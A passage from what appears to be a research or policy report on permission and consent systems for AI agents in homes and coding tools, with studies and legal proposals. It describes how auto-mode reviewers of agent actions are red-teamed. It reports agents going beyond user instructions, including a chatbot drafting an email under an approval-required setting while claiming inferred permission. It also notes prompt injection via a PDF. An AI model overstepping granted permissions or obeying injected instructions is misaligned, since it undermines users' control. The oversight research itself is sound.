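Answering the prompts would also take the family about 50 hours a year if each took 16 seconds, the median for the short prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study. At 33 seconds, the median for the prompts that worked best, it would take about 100 hours. Few people would accept that from a product they had bought to save time, so most would probably look for an "always allow" button.

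The 13.6% figure may be too pessimistic for homes, because "Unlock the front door for Dave?" is much easier to understand than a line of code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people from outside the software industry approved each everyday action separately. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. At that rate, about 4 of the family's 11 harmful requests would get through instead of 9. However, the participants judged only 18 actions, 7 of which went too far, so they didn't have time to get tired or see the long run of harmless requests that a family would.

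The number of harmful requests also matters less than how serious each one is. One unlocked door could be far worse than nine unwanted magazine subscriptions. Asking for approval more often also doesn't help a partner or guest who never sees the prompts.

There is still a good case for asking about some actions. Someone at home may know that Dave is an ex-partner who should no longer have a key, but an automated reviewer would know this only if somebody had told it. A reviewer trained on programming might therefore do much worse with locks and messages than the 89% it achieved with commands, and people might do better.

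People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more. They watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is encouraging for programmers, who often sit in front of the screen while the agent works, but a family that asks an agent to deal with its mail is unlikely to watch it.

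### A new default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps, which many people use for work other than programming. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, from version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan. Users who had already set a different default may see a prompt asking whether to change it. For everyone else, the new default determines who reviews the agent's actions unless they switch back.

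Auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Some actions still need a person's approval in every mode, according to Anthropic's help page *permission modes*.

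A reviewer's false alarms matter too, because one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's tests for the March version, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, the family with 10,950 requests a year would get about 44 mistaken refusals, which seems tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

Results from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A language model also graded the harm. Anthropic had an outside company, Apollo Research, attack the reviewer. After improvements,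 the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic tested the March version of the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, did not mention a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Pochampally's three students also disagreed about how far an instruction extends, so the problem lies partly in the instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

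Anthropic gave better reasons for changing its default than Amazon did for moving people to Alexa+, because it measured how well the old default protected users and published the result. But Anthropic also gains from the change, since agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer, and it supplies both the agent and the reviewer.

Protecting a user better doesn't mean she has consented. She can reasonably let someone else check an agent's work if she knows she is doing so and roughly what the checker will allow. A user who notices only that the prompts have stopped knows neither. Still, she has probably lost less than it seems, because clicking "allow" on 97% of requests, often without reading them, was not informed consent either.

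## Permission systems that ask less often and limit more

Claude Code users can answer every permission prompt themselves or let a language model review the agent's actions. Researchers have proposed many systems between these two. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, July 2026) surveys 21 of them and compares them with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. All 21 let permissions differ from user to user. A company that set one rule for everybody might, for example, let its agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. That would frustrate a customer who books through a small travel agency, and it would not help one who never wants to share a passport number.

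### From a user's wish to a working limit

In a permission system, the user first specifies what she wants by choosing "always", "once" or "never" from a menu, writing a sentence in ordinary English, or writing code. The system then derives a rule that its software can apply. Sometimes her menu choice is already the rule. In other systems, a language model translates her sentence into a rule or, without asking her, guesses one from the task she has set. Finally, the system enforces the rule when the agent tries to act. An ordinary program or another AI model can check the action, or the system can ask the user whether to allow it.

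Mistakes can happen at each stage. If a user writes "Don't give strangers our address", a language model might turn this into a rule that blocks the street address but not a map link to the house. Even if the rule covers both, an AI judge might let a message with the address go to a buyer who claims to be a cousin.

Michael and Roesner looked for systems that take little effort to use, have rules written in a precise formal language, and enforce those rules deterministically, meaning that the same action always gets the same answer. They concluded that no system fully combined all three properties. But they list one system, FORGE, under all three, so their conclusion may be slightly too strong. Still, none of the 21 systems came with a proof that its enforcement software worked correctly.

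Two other results matter more for consent. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, two of those only between sessions. Another two learned new rules from users' answers without letting them prevent or reverse this. Being able to change an answer is a basic condition of informed consent, so a system that never allows it fails that condition even if it enforces the first answer perfectly.

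The survey also found only one system, GuardAgent, that addressed malicious users in a shared system. Most of the others guarded against outsiders or the agent's own mistakes, which would do little for someone whose partner uses the household agent to monitor her. Only GAAP allowed for users who want to keep data from the company that provides the agent.

The commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions, but their settings did not always do what the labels suggested. Anthropic's Claude chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval", yet it created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times. A draft does little harm, and they had asked for an email, but a user who picks that setting will expect the chatbot to ask. They also found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's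 desktop agent, to withdraw a file permission from an old session. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. These tests ran between May and July, so the companies may have changed the products since.

### Judging a flow by its context

A permission that names only a tool leaves out most of what determines whether an action is acceptable. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. Whether this is appropriate depends on what the email contains, whether the user wanted to clear out trash or erase something sensitive, and whether the account is for work or personal use.

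Helen Nissenbaum applies similar reasoning to privacy in her theory of contextual integrity. Under the theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends what to whom, about whom, and on what terms. A seller who gives a buyer a pickup address after they agree on a price and a time follows the normal terms of a sale. If the seller's agent gives the address to someone who is still haggling, or the buyer passes it on to an advertiser, the flow breaks those terms, even though the address is equally secret in every case.

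Software practitioners seem to judge agents' permissions by context. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, they judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the environment, and 22.4% of those surveyed refused blanket permissions. Contextual integrity works best where people already share expectations, as buyers and sellers do about a pickup address. People have few shared expectations yet about what one family's agent may tell another's, so a designer cannot look up the right rule.

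### Predicting the user's answer

A permission system could ask less often by learning to predict its user's answers. To test this, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people in the United States to imagine they were training a personal assistant, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Each person worked through 20 scenarios, such as booking a flight or controlling the lights, and decided which data the assistant could share. They answered yes or no, and chose whether to make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

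Participants chose "always share" in 55% of decisions about lighting but only 22% of those about finance. Most were fairly consistent within a subject, and many agreed with one another, so a prediction system could learn from their choices.

The system first finds people who have made decisions similar to the user's, using collaborative filtering, a technique that online shops use to recommend products. A language model then uses the most reliable of the resulting suggestions, along with the user's past decisions, her age, education and gender, and her attitudes to AI and privacy, to predict whether she would allow the request. It also rates its confidence in the prediction. An assistant could act on the confident predictions and ask her about the rest.

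The predictions matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time, but a system that allowed every request would have been right 69% of the time, because participants allowed that share of the requests in the test. Without any past decisions from the user, the model was slightly less accurate than that baseline, at 66.9%. Including the user's answers to between one and four scenarios raised its accuracy to 77.7%. The researchers tested the model only on permanent answers, which made up fewer than half the total. They left out the cases in which people wanted to decide again next time, which are probably harder to predict.

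When the model acted only on its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests. For the family with 10,950 requests a year, it would handle about 2,800 automatically and get about 160 of them wrong, leaving more than 8,000 for the family to answer. Some of the mistakes would be annoying but fairly safe, because in the smart-home scenarios, where overall accuracy was lowest at 80.1%, the model often refused to share data that people would have shared.

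Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, which may differ from what they would have chosen after more thought. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A model trained on careless approvals will repeat them and still be scored as accurate. Someone who clicks "allow" for a month out of approval fatigue could teach her assistant to stop asking. The assistant would be safer if it learned only from decisions she later confirmed, for example while reviewing a log of its actions.

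Attackers could also influence the predictions. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* includes a warning that instructions hidden in a PDF could gradually change which data the system treats as necessary.

A predicted "yes" assumes what the user would have said, much as presumed consent does in medicine. That may be good enough for lighting, but it is a poor basis for unlocking a door, where the most important request is the rare one that differs from all the earlier ones.

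### Rules written in advance

Users can set rules in advance so that an agent doesn't have to wait for their answers. Yan's August 2026 experiment, which produced the 59.6% figure for approving everyday actions one at a time, also tested whether such rules protect people. The 113 participants, all in the United States, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and travel plans.

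Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant tried to call the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, delete an old timesheet, announce the trip publicly, and read bank transactions and private messages.

One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each. No option was preselected.

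| | Approved every action | Automatic review first | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules protected people less well than approving every action did, by 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also protected people less well than automatic review, by 14.5 points, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. The rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything, but did not reliably save time over such a short day.

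Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving those decisions for later. Of the 245 instances of overreach the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "automatic" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went back to the participants as prompts, and they approved 133. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach with no drawback, but participants could not have known that in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose one.

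It is unclear why people who had set rules approved so much. Part of the difference may be that the strictest participants chose "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts, but this cannot explain most of it. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose to be asked, and 19 of them then approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused it, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 32% of the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the system had already filtered out anything serious. All three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being protected.

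Some of the approvals may have been sensible. All 31 participants in the rules group who got a prompt about calling the airport approved it, presumably because they thought the call would help. Excluding that action, the rules group still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action. Nearly half the rules group (17 of 35) approved at least one action even though they had said before the simulation that the assistant should never do something similar. They may have changed their minds or stopped paying attention, but the results don't show which.

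Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, and the session lasted about 11 minutes. More than half of the rules group joined in a later round of recruitment that assigned everyone to that group. Among the people Yan assigned at random, the gap between setting rules and approving every action was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

A permission system also has to recognize which actions a rule covers. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted software tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked, although the test deliberately included difficult cases.

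These results count against broad rules more than against rules in general. Few people want to let an assistant send either every message or none, so "ask me first" is a reasonable answer when those are the other choices. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new ones. For actions that are easy to reverse, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel.

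### Narrow options in place of "allow"

People may find it easier to choose a narrow rule when they are responding to a real request. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, which offers narrower and broader permissions instead of a plain "allow" or "always allow".

When an agent tries to act, ConLeash records where the data comes from, where it is going, how sensitive it is and what the action would change. It compares this with what the user has already permitted. If those permissions cover the action, it goes ahead. If the action breaks a firm rule, such as a ban on sending files from outside one folder, ConLeash blocks it. Otherwise the user sees a prompt with several options, such as allowing the action for one file, everything in its folder or the whole project, and her choice becomes a rule for next time. A household agent could similarly offer "this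 buyer", "any buyer for this keyboard" and "any Marketplace buyer" instead of the "always allow" that Muse offered Robb.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary permission screen on similar tasks. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% on the ordinary screen, where a lasting permission covered everything the tool could do. These choices let 41.9% of the agent's actions go ahead without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. The researchers recruited the participants through university department mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine used AI agents every day, so they were probably more comfortable with such choices than most householders.

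The participants also wrote 48 firm rules in their own words, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45. The other three failed because they were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". Many families would phrase a rule that way, so a household version would need to ask what "touch" means.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions recorded by software developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, while Claude Code's auto mode caught six. The researchers acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose. It checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so it may approve an ordinary deletion in a folder the user never mentioned. An agent could use both systems.

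A new prompt at the right moment helps only if the user makes a good decision, and Yan's participants often approved what the assistant proposed. A tired user may also pick the widest option to minimize interruptions. ConLeash uses a language model to describe each action before checking it, so a wrong description can lead to a missed or needless prompt. It also can't yet express time limits such as "allow for today".

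### Permissions that end with the task

Least privilege, a principle of computer security since 1975, means giving a program or person only the access needed for the job. Companies usually apply it by role, because resetting an employee's access for every task would take too long. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents don't have this problem, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the necessary permissions when the user assigns the work.

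Suppose someone asks an agent to let a plumber in at three o'clock. The system works out that the agent needs to open the front door once, between 2:45 and 3:30. It issues a digital credential for that purpose and cancels it afterwards. The agent gets no access to the back door or the camera recordings, so it can't misuse them even if it misbehaves.

The system should check permission again when the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies agents that take lasting actions based on permission that is no longer valid. If a plumber cancels at 2:50, an agent that last checked at 2:45 might still unlock the door for whoever arrives.

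*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) covers limits on the choice of tool, the details of each action, the data returned to the agent, and the authority it can pass to a sub-agent. For a grocery order, the system could restrict the agent to one shop and $80, show it the receipt but not the full card number, and prevent the shop's own agent from placing further orders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends requiring fresh authorization for any action outside the current task, even if the agent received broader permissions at setup.

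People could set such limits in ordinary language. With a system called *AC4A* (2026), a user can ask to give an agent access to her calendar for July, then check and edit the permission the system writes. But permissions can overlap, so if she grants access for July and later for the whole year, removing the July permission leaves her July appointments open to the agent. A better "remove" button would show her what the agent can still see.

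A standing permission lasts until the user remembers to revoke it, but one with an end date stops unless she renews it. If permissions expired, most of the active ones would be ones that somebody had recently wanted. Renewing them takes little attention. A household with ten one-month permissions would get 120 renewal requests a year, about 1% of the 10,950 it would get if the agent asked about everything.

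Some people will renew permissions without thinking. Expiry, like revocation, also can't undo a disclosure that has already happened. It would not have protected Robb, whose address reached the buyer on the same day he let Muse handle his listings.

The boundaries of a task can also be unclear. "Sort out dinner on Friday" might require access to a calendar, a grocery account, a credit card and messages to guests. The agent will stop halfway if the system allows too little, but allowing too much brings back the broad standing permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an attacker's text could cause the system to define a task too broadly. It adds that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate these systems, and sensibly proposes counting wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

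### Comparing designs with simulated users

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing permission systems under the same conditions. It tests six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts. Users' answers could significantly improve privacy and security, and AI assistance could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design performed best in every scenario, and the paper concludes that designers have to plan for tired users.

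Because its users were simulated, Janus can show how a design performs when people answer carelessly, but not how often a real family would do so. It is most useful for finding weaknesses before a company tests a product on people. For example, one design turned a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan, a rule that suited one case did not necessarily suit a later one.

An agent should leave some decisions to the user because only the user knows the relevant facts. Brigham and colleagues describe an agent that receives an email asking for the details of a family reunion, from someone who may or may not be a relative. A rule that allows sharing with relatives doesn't help the agent decide, and a prediction based on past emails could easily be wrong, but the user may recognize the name.

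### Five permissions in one home

The table below applies these ideas to an imaginary household. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested this particular set of rules.

| Action | Can the household reverse it? | Who is affected? | Starting default | Who may authorize it? | When does permission expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the lights | Yes, immediately | People in the room | On | Anyone at home | No expiry needed |
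| Reorder groceries | Usually, until the shop sends them | The person who pays, and everyone who eats them | Off until the payer sets a list and a spending limit | The person who pays | After three months without an order |
| Give out the home address | No | Everyone who lives there | Ask each time and name the recipient | An adult who lives there | When the sale or delivery is finished |
| Unlock the front door | They can lock it again, but someone may already be inside | Everyone in the home and their belongings | Ask each time | An adult who lives there, for a named visitor | At the end of the visitor's arrival window |
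| Share a clip of a guest | No, once someone else has seen it | The guest and anyone else in the clip | Off | The camera's owner and the guest, or a parent if the guest is a young child | After sharing that clip once with the agreed recipient |

The starting defaults depend on how much worse a wrong "yes" would be than a wrong "no". If the agent dims the lights when nobody wanted it to, someone can turn them up again, so predicting what people want is good enough. Groceries suit a rule with a spending limit, because the payer can judge in advance what a normal order looks like. The address suits a narrow option that names the buyer, because that is the fact the user most needs. The door needs a permission that expires and a prompt when the visitor arrives.

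The guest in the clip has no account with the agent, so none of the four designs lets her answer. The owner has to ask her in person, or the software could blur her before the clip leaves the house. Either is slower than tapping "share", but a guest's interests should count whether or not she has the app.

If 28 of such a household's 30 daily requests concerned lights, heating and groceries within the limit, only two a day would need an answer. At 33 seconds each, those 730 prompts a year would take just under seven hours, compared with about 100 hours if the agent asked about everything. The family would be safer only if most of the harmful requests were among those it still had to answer, which is plausible for requests about doors and addresses but less so for a scam disguised as a normal grocery order.

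If only certain people may authorize an action, the agent has to identify who is speaking. Alexa's Voice ID works only for people who let Amazon save their recordings. A household that wants both privacy and control over the lock would need another method, such as having an adult approve the request on her own phone. An abusive partner could still approve a request that puts someone else in the home at risk, so the other adults should also be able to see who has permission to enter and refuse that permission.

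## Legal duties and defaults that do not rely on the user's choice

These permission systems help a household only if its provider offers one and somebody at home picks sensible settings. US car safety standards, by contrast, apply to every new car whether or not the buyer has heard of them. Some existing and proposed laws would similarly give providers of AI agents duties that apply regardless of what the user chooses.

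### Protective defaults

Since 2018, Article 25 of the GDPR has required companies to process, by default, only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. If a user asks an agent to manage her online sales, it should start with access to her listings and her buyers' messages, and should not have access to her photos or medical appointments unless she adds them. Yoon, in *The AI-Powered Smart Home*, would also require every new smart device to start on its most private setting.

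Article 25 of the GDPR limits default processing to the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit is weaker than it appears because the provider describes the purpose, and almost any data can be considered necessary for "running your household". The article also covers personal data rather than actions, so it does little about an agent that buys the wrong item.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed broader rules in the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would forbid any trader to run an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some breaches. Its blacklist of ten designs includes fake notifications and repeated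 attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). An assistant that kept asking for a user's email after she had refused might break the rule against repeated attempts.

The proposal is more cautious about defaults. For features that can encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and some AI interactions, companies would mainly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, fears that users will again face confusing controls like those on cookie banners. She notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure is weak evidence of what the wider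 public wants, but the Alexa+ upgrade is a better reason to share her worry, since an off switch helps only those who notice it. The Commission went further for children, proposing that virtual currencies in games stay off until a parent approves them.

Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, argued in 2025 that the EU Digital Fairness Act needed explicit rules for agents that make purchases (reported in MLex, *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says*, 2025). The proposed act includes such rules, and Busch says in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that they should keep consumers in control of automated purchases. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect people well where agents are concerned.

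One of the clearest improvements concerns free trials. A paid contract would begin only if the consumer expressly confirmed it when the trial ended, so silence would end the arrangement, not extend it as it did with Prime. A company that offered an agent free for three months would need the consumer's confirmation at the end of that period before charging. Busch points out that the rule would not cover a trial costing one euro.

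Apple, Google and TikTok have objected that existing EU law already covers these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are partly right, because the EU's Digital Services Act already bans deceptive interfaces. But that ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by older consumer law or the GDPR. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the new proposal, and the timetable cited in Busch and colleagues' article would make it fully binding by 2030.

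### Loyalty and care

*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) lists Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog among the legal scholars who want companies that hold personal data to owe duties like those of a doctor or financial adviser. Balkin calls such companies "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary has to put the other person's interests first, because that person has less power or knowledge and depends on the fiduciary. Yoon wants smart-home companies to owe the same duty, regardless of what users have agreed to.

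A duty of loyalty suits household agents well. A shop's agent could not steer a user to a worse product that earned the shop more, or ask for her whole inbox when it needed only one receipt. She would not have to spot the conflict of interest herself, which most people failed to do when a chatbot promoted sponsored books. Solove would also use the duty to strike down terms that force users into arbitration, unless arbitration left their rights as strong as before.

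A duty of loyalty is less clear when the options are close. A shop's agent might suggest the shop's own detergent because it is 50 cents cheaper, although it arrives a day later. A court could find this suggestion loyal or disloyal, depending on what the user cares about. The company's directors also answer to shareholders, who profit when users buy more and share more data.

In a home, the provider also has to know whom it owes loyalty to. If it owes loyalty only to the account holder, it might help him track his partner. A duty to everyone who lives with the agent would be fairer, but no company can put all of them first when their interests conflict. A modest duty of care would be easier to apply. The provider would have to take reasonable steps to avoid harming anyone the agent affects, including guests.

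Lawmakers have enacted little of this. Solove wrote in 2024 that some privacy laws contain similar duties, but that most have no meaningful version of them and that regulators often enforce them weakly.

### Consent with limited force

Solove would keep consent but let it give companies only a weak, limited license. The law often treats consent as all or nothing, so a single "yes" lets a company do a great deal. He thinks most people understand too little about data use for their agreement to justify that, and he calls such agreement "murky consent".

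A company relying on that license would have a duty to ask for consent in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society. A household agent might need only a simple notice to dim the lights, but access to the front door would call for a warning and a pause before the user could accept.

Users' expectations would matter most after setup. Solove considers a company that starts training AI on people's data and mentions this in its privacy notice. If people would not reasonably expect that use, neither the notice nor a click on "accept" would make it valid. The same reasoning could apply to an assistant that users signed up for to search the web and that later gains the ability to send email.

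US law has already moved from narrow to broad consent for disclosing what people watch. A federal law used to require a customer's agreement each time a company disclosed a video she had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, a 2012 amendment allowed one agreement to cover everything she watches for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran argues that people who give blanket consent may forget the few videos they would rather keep private. Under murky consent, a blanket agreement would still cover ordinary films, but not a disclosure that would surprise the customer.

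Solove also warns that clearer consent can make things worse, because a documented "yes" emboldens companies. "Always allow" fits that description. But many people in the browser-extension experiment refused cookies when they had a clear way to do so. Asking clearly still helps, provided the company doesn't treat a "yes" as permission for everything.

The proposal's biggest weakness is its vagueness, but Solove regards this as a strength. He argues that companies will be careful with other people's data if they are never sure how far their license extends. German online retailers, however, object to vague terms. In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), Elisa Rudolph, a lawyer for their association, complains that under the EU proposal traders would have to prove they did not know that an advertising audience included vulnerable people.

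For agents, the retailers have a point. A company can postpone a new advertising scheme while its lawyers debate it, but an agent has to decide within seconds whether to answer a buyer. A nervous provider would probably make its agent ask the user about everything, and people who get too many prompts stop reading them. Regulators could help by publishing examples for common actions, such as sharing an address or unlocking a door, and leaving unusual cases to the courts.

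### Uses that no permission allows

Solove points out that shoppers can choose unhealthy food but can't consent to tainted food. In Europe, people already can't consent to some uses of their data. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, and from aiming profile-based ads at people they know to be minors. The Digital Fairness Act would extend both bans to other traders, which could include companies that sell household agents. Yoon adds that the EU's AI Act, already in force, prohibits some forms of manipulation by AI.

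Most users would lose very little from such a ban. An agent could still read a clinic's letter to book an appointment, but its provider could not use the diagnosis to choose ads, even if the user had pressed "allow" for everything. The user would get the same help and have one less thing to check.

The bans have gaps in the home. The one protecting children would apply only if the trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that it was dealing with a minor, and traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. A company could plausibly say that it doesn't know who is talking to a shared speaker. In its impact assessment, the Commission favored a wider ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising leaves it out. That ban would have been well suited to regulating agents, which can often infer from messages and purchases that someone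 is lonely or short of money.

If a ban made free, ad-supported agents unprofitable, people who would happily accept the ads would lose that option. An alternative is to set a minimum price for personal data. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, suggest that companies buying personal data should pay people at least 66% of its expected value. If a household's data were worth $30 a year, the household would get about $20. The rule would stop companies from buying years of records with a one-time discount, but they would hire experts to argue that the data was worth much less. It also wouldn't help a guest whose conversation was part of the data the household sold.

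### Paying for an agent's mistakes

The federal E-SIGN Act, like the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, lets an electronic agent's contract bind a user, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to her. Pasquale and Carter note that neither law settles whether the developer must compensate a user for the agent's mistake, and they say the law on developers' liability is still developing. A user may therefore have to pay for something she never wanted and then sue to recover the money.

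A user harmed by an agent may not know whom to sue. Yoon observes that smart-home data passes between device makers, voice-assistant platforms and app developers, with liability so divided that none of them takes responsibility. A workable rule would make the company that sold the user the agent pay first and let it recover the money from the others. The rule would cover harmful acts that a careful agent would have avoided, even if the user had given a broad permission that included them.

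Liability would also give the provider a reason to work out when asking users is worthwhile. Suppose one address disclosure in 10,000 causes $5,000 of harm, an average of 50 cents per disclosure. A prompt that takes 16 seconds costs about 9 cents if the user's time is worth $20 an hour. Asking is worthwhile if users stop at least 18% of the harmful disclosures (0.089 / 0.50). The dollar amounts and the risk are invented, but experimental results fall on both sides of that threshold. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved every action, while Anthropic's testers refused fewer than 14% of dangerous commands. A liable provider would therefore have reason to measure how often its own users stop harmful disclosures.

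Providers could defeat the purpose of these duties by asking users to approve everything and then blaming them for saying yes. A user's approval should therefore count in the provider's favor only if the user could reasonably have recognized the danger from the prompt. This rule would lead to court disputes about what each prompt showed, but providers could settle many of them by keeping copies of the prompts.

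### Software that answers for the user

Technology can also take over some of the user's work. With Global Privacy Control, which California enforces, she turns on a browser setting once, and the browser then sends every website she visits a signal not to sell or share her data. A household agent could also send this signal when it visits websites for her.

A signal like this suits someone who always wants to refuse. Solove doubts that software can automate more complicated choices, because people weigh the risk of sharing data against what they get in return, and both vary from case to case. Pasquale and Carter are more hopeful. They imagine a short interview in which the user explains what she objects to, much as patients record their wishes for end-of-life care. An "automated consumer agent" would then read each company's terms and reject the ones she would dislike. CLAUDETTE, an earlier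 system trained on 50 consumer contracts, detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses, and today's language models can probably do better.

The user still has to get this software from somebody, and the companies with the most money to spend on it often want her data. Pasquale and Carter predict that such companies might jointly develop lenient agents and market them as privacy tools, while app stores rank stricter ones lower. A lenient agent could play down the risks of the terms it explains, or collect data itself on the pretext of needing it to give advice. Pasquale and Carter call this the "NetChoice" approach, after a trade association that challenges technology regulation in court and whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta.

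This forecast is based partly on search engines, where paid results have become harder to tell apart from the rest. It is plausible for homes because Amazon and Meta already supply household agents and could easily add a feature that answers consent requests. Even without deceiving users, the feature could accept borderline requests unless told otherwise. A user who never opened its settings would then be accepting a default again, and this one would apply to every company at once.

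Pasquale and Carter suggest that governments could license these agents, make them fiduciaries, or pay for public ones, as the US government did with its free tax-filing software. Nonprofits such as Consumer Reports could also supply them. The European Law Institute has proposed making suppliers disclose conflicts of interest, but that would still depend on users reading a notice. A public test would be more useful. A regulator could give every agent the same preferences and the same hundred requests, then publish how often each accepted something the user would have refused.

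Strict agents may also need legal protection. Facebook banned the developer of Unfollow Everything, a tool that emptied people's news feeds, and small developers can rarely afford to fight such bans in court. Companies might also penalize users whose software refuses. California bars businesses from discriminating against people who use their privacy rights, but Solove points out that a business may still charge these people more if the difference reflects what their data is worth to the business. Pasquale and Carter themselves regard automated agents as second best to strong data regulation, which they consider very unlikely at the US federal level.

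### The rules applied to a disclosed address

Suppose a user presses "always allow" so that an agent can handle her online sales, and the agent gives a buyer her home address before she has heard about the deal, as Muse did to Robb. The table compares the effect each rule would have had.

| Rule | Who holds the duty | Effect on the disclosure | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective default | The provider | Prevents it, if "always allow" leaves out the address until she adds it separately | One extra question per sale, unless she changes the setting |
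| Duty of loyalty | The provider | Probably none, since the provider gained little by telling the buyer | Very low |
| Duty of care | The provider | Mostly compensates her afterwards | Some extra questions |
| Murky consent | The provider | Makes her permission invalid for this disclosure, if sellers reasonably expect to be asked | Hard to predict; a cautious provider may ask too often |
| Ban on giving out a home address without confirmation | The provider | Prevents it | She can never leave a home pickup entirely to the agent |
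| Liability | The seller of the agent, who may recover from others | Compensates her afterwards | A higher price or more questions |
| Automated consent | The supplier of the software | Prevents it, if the software picks "ask me" instead of "always allow" | Low, if the software knows what she wants |

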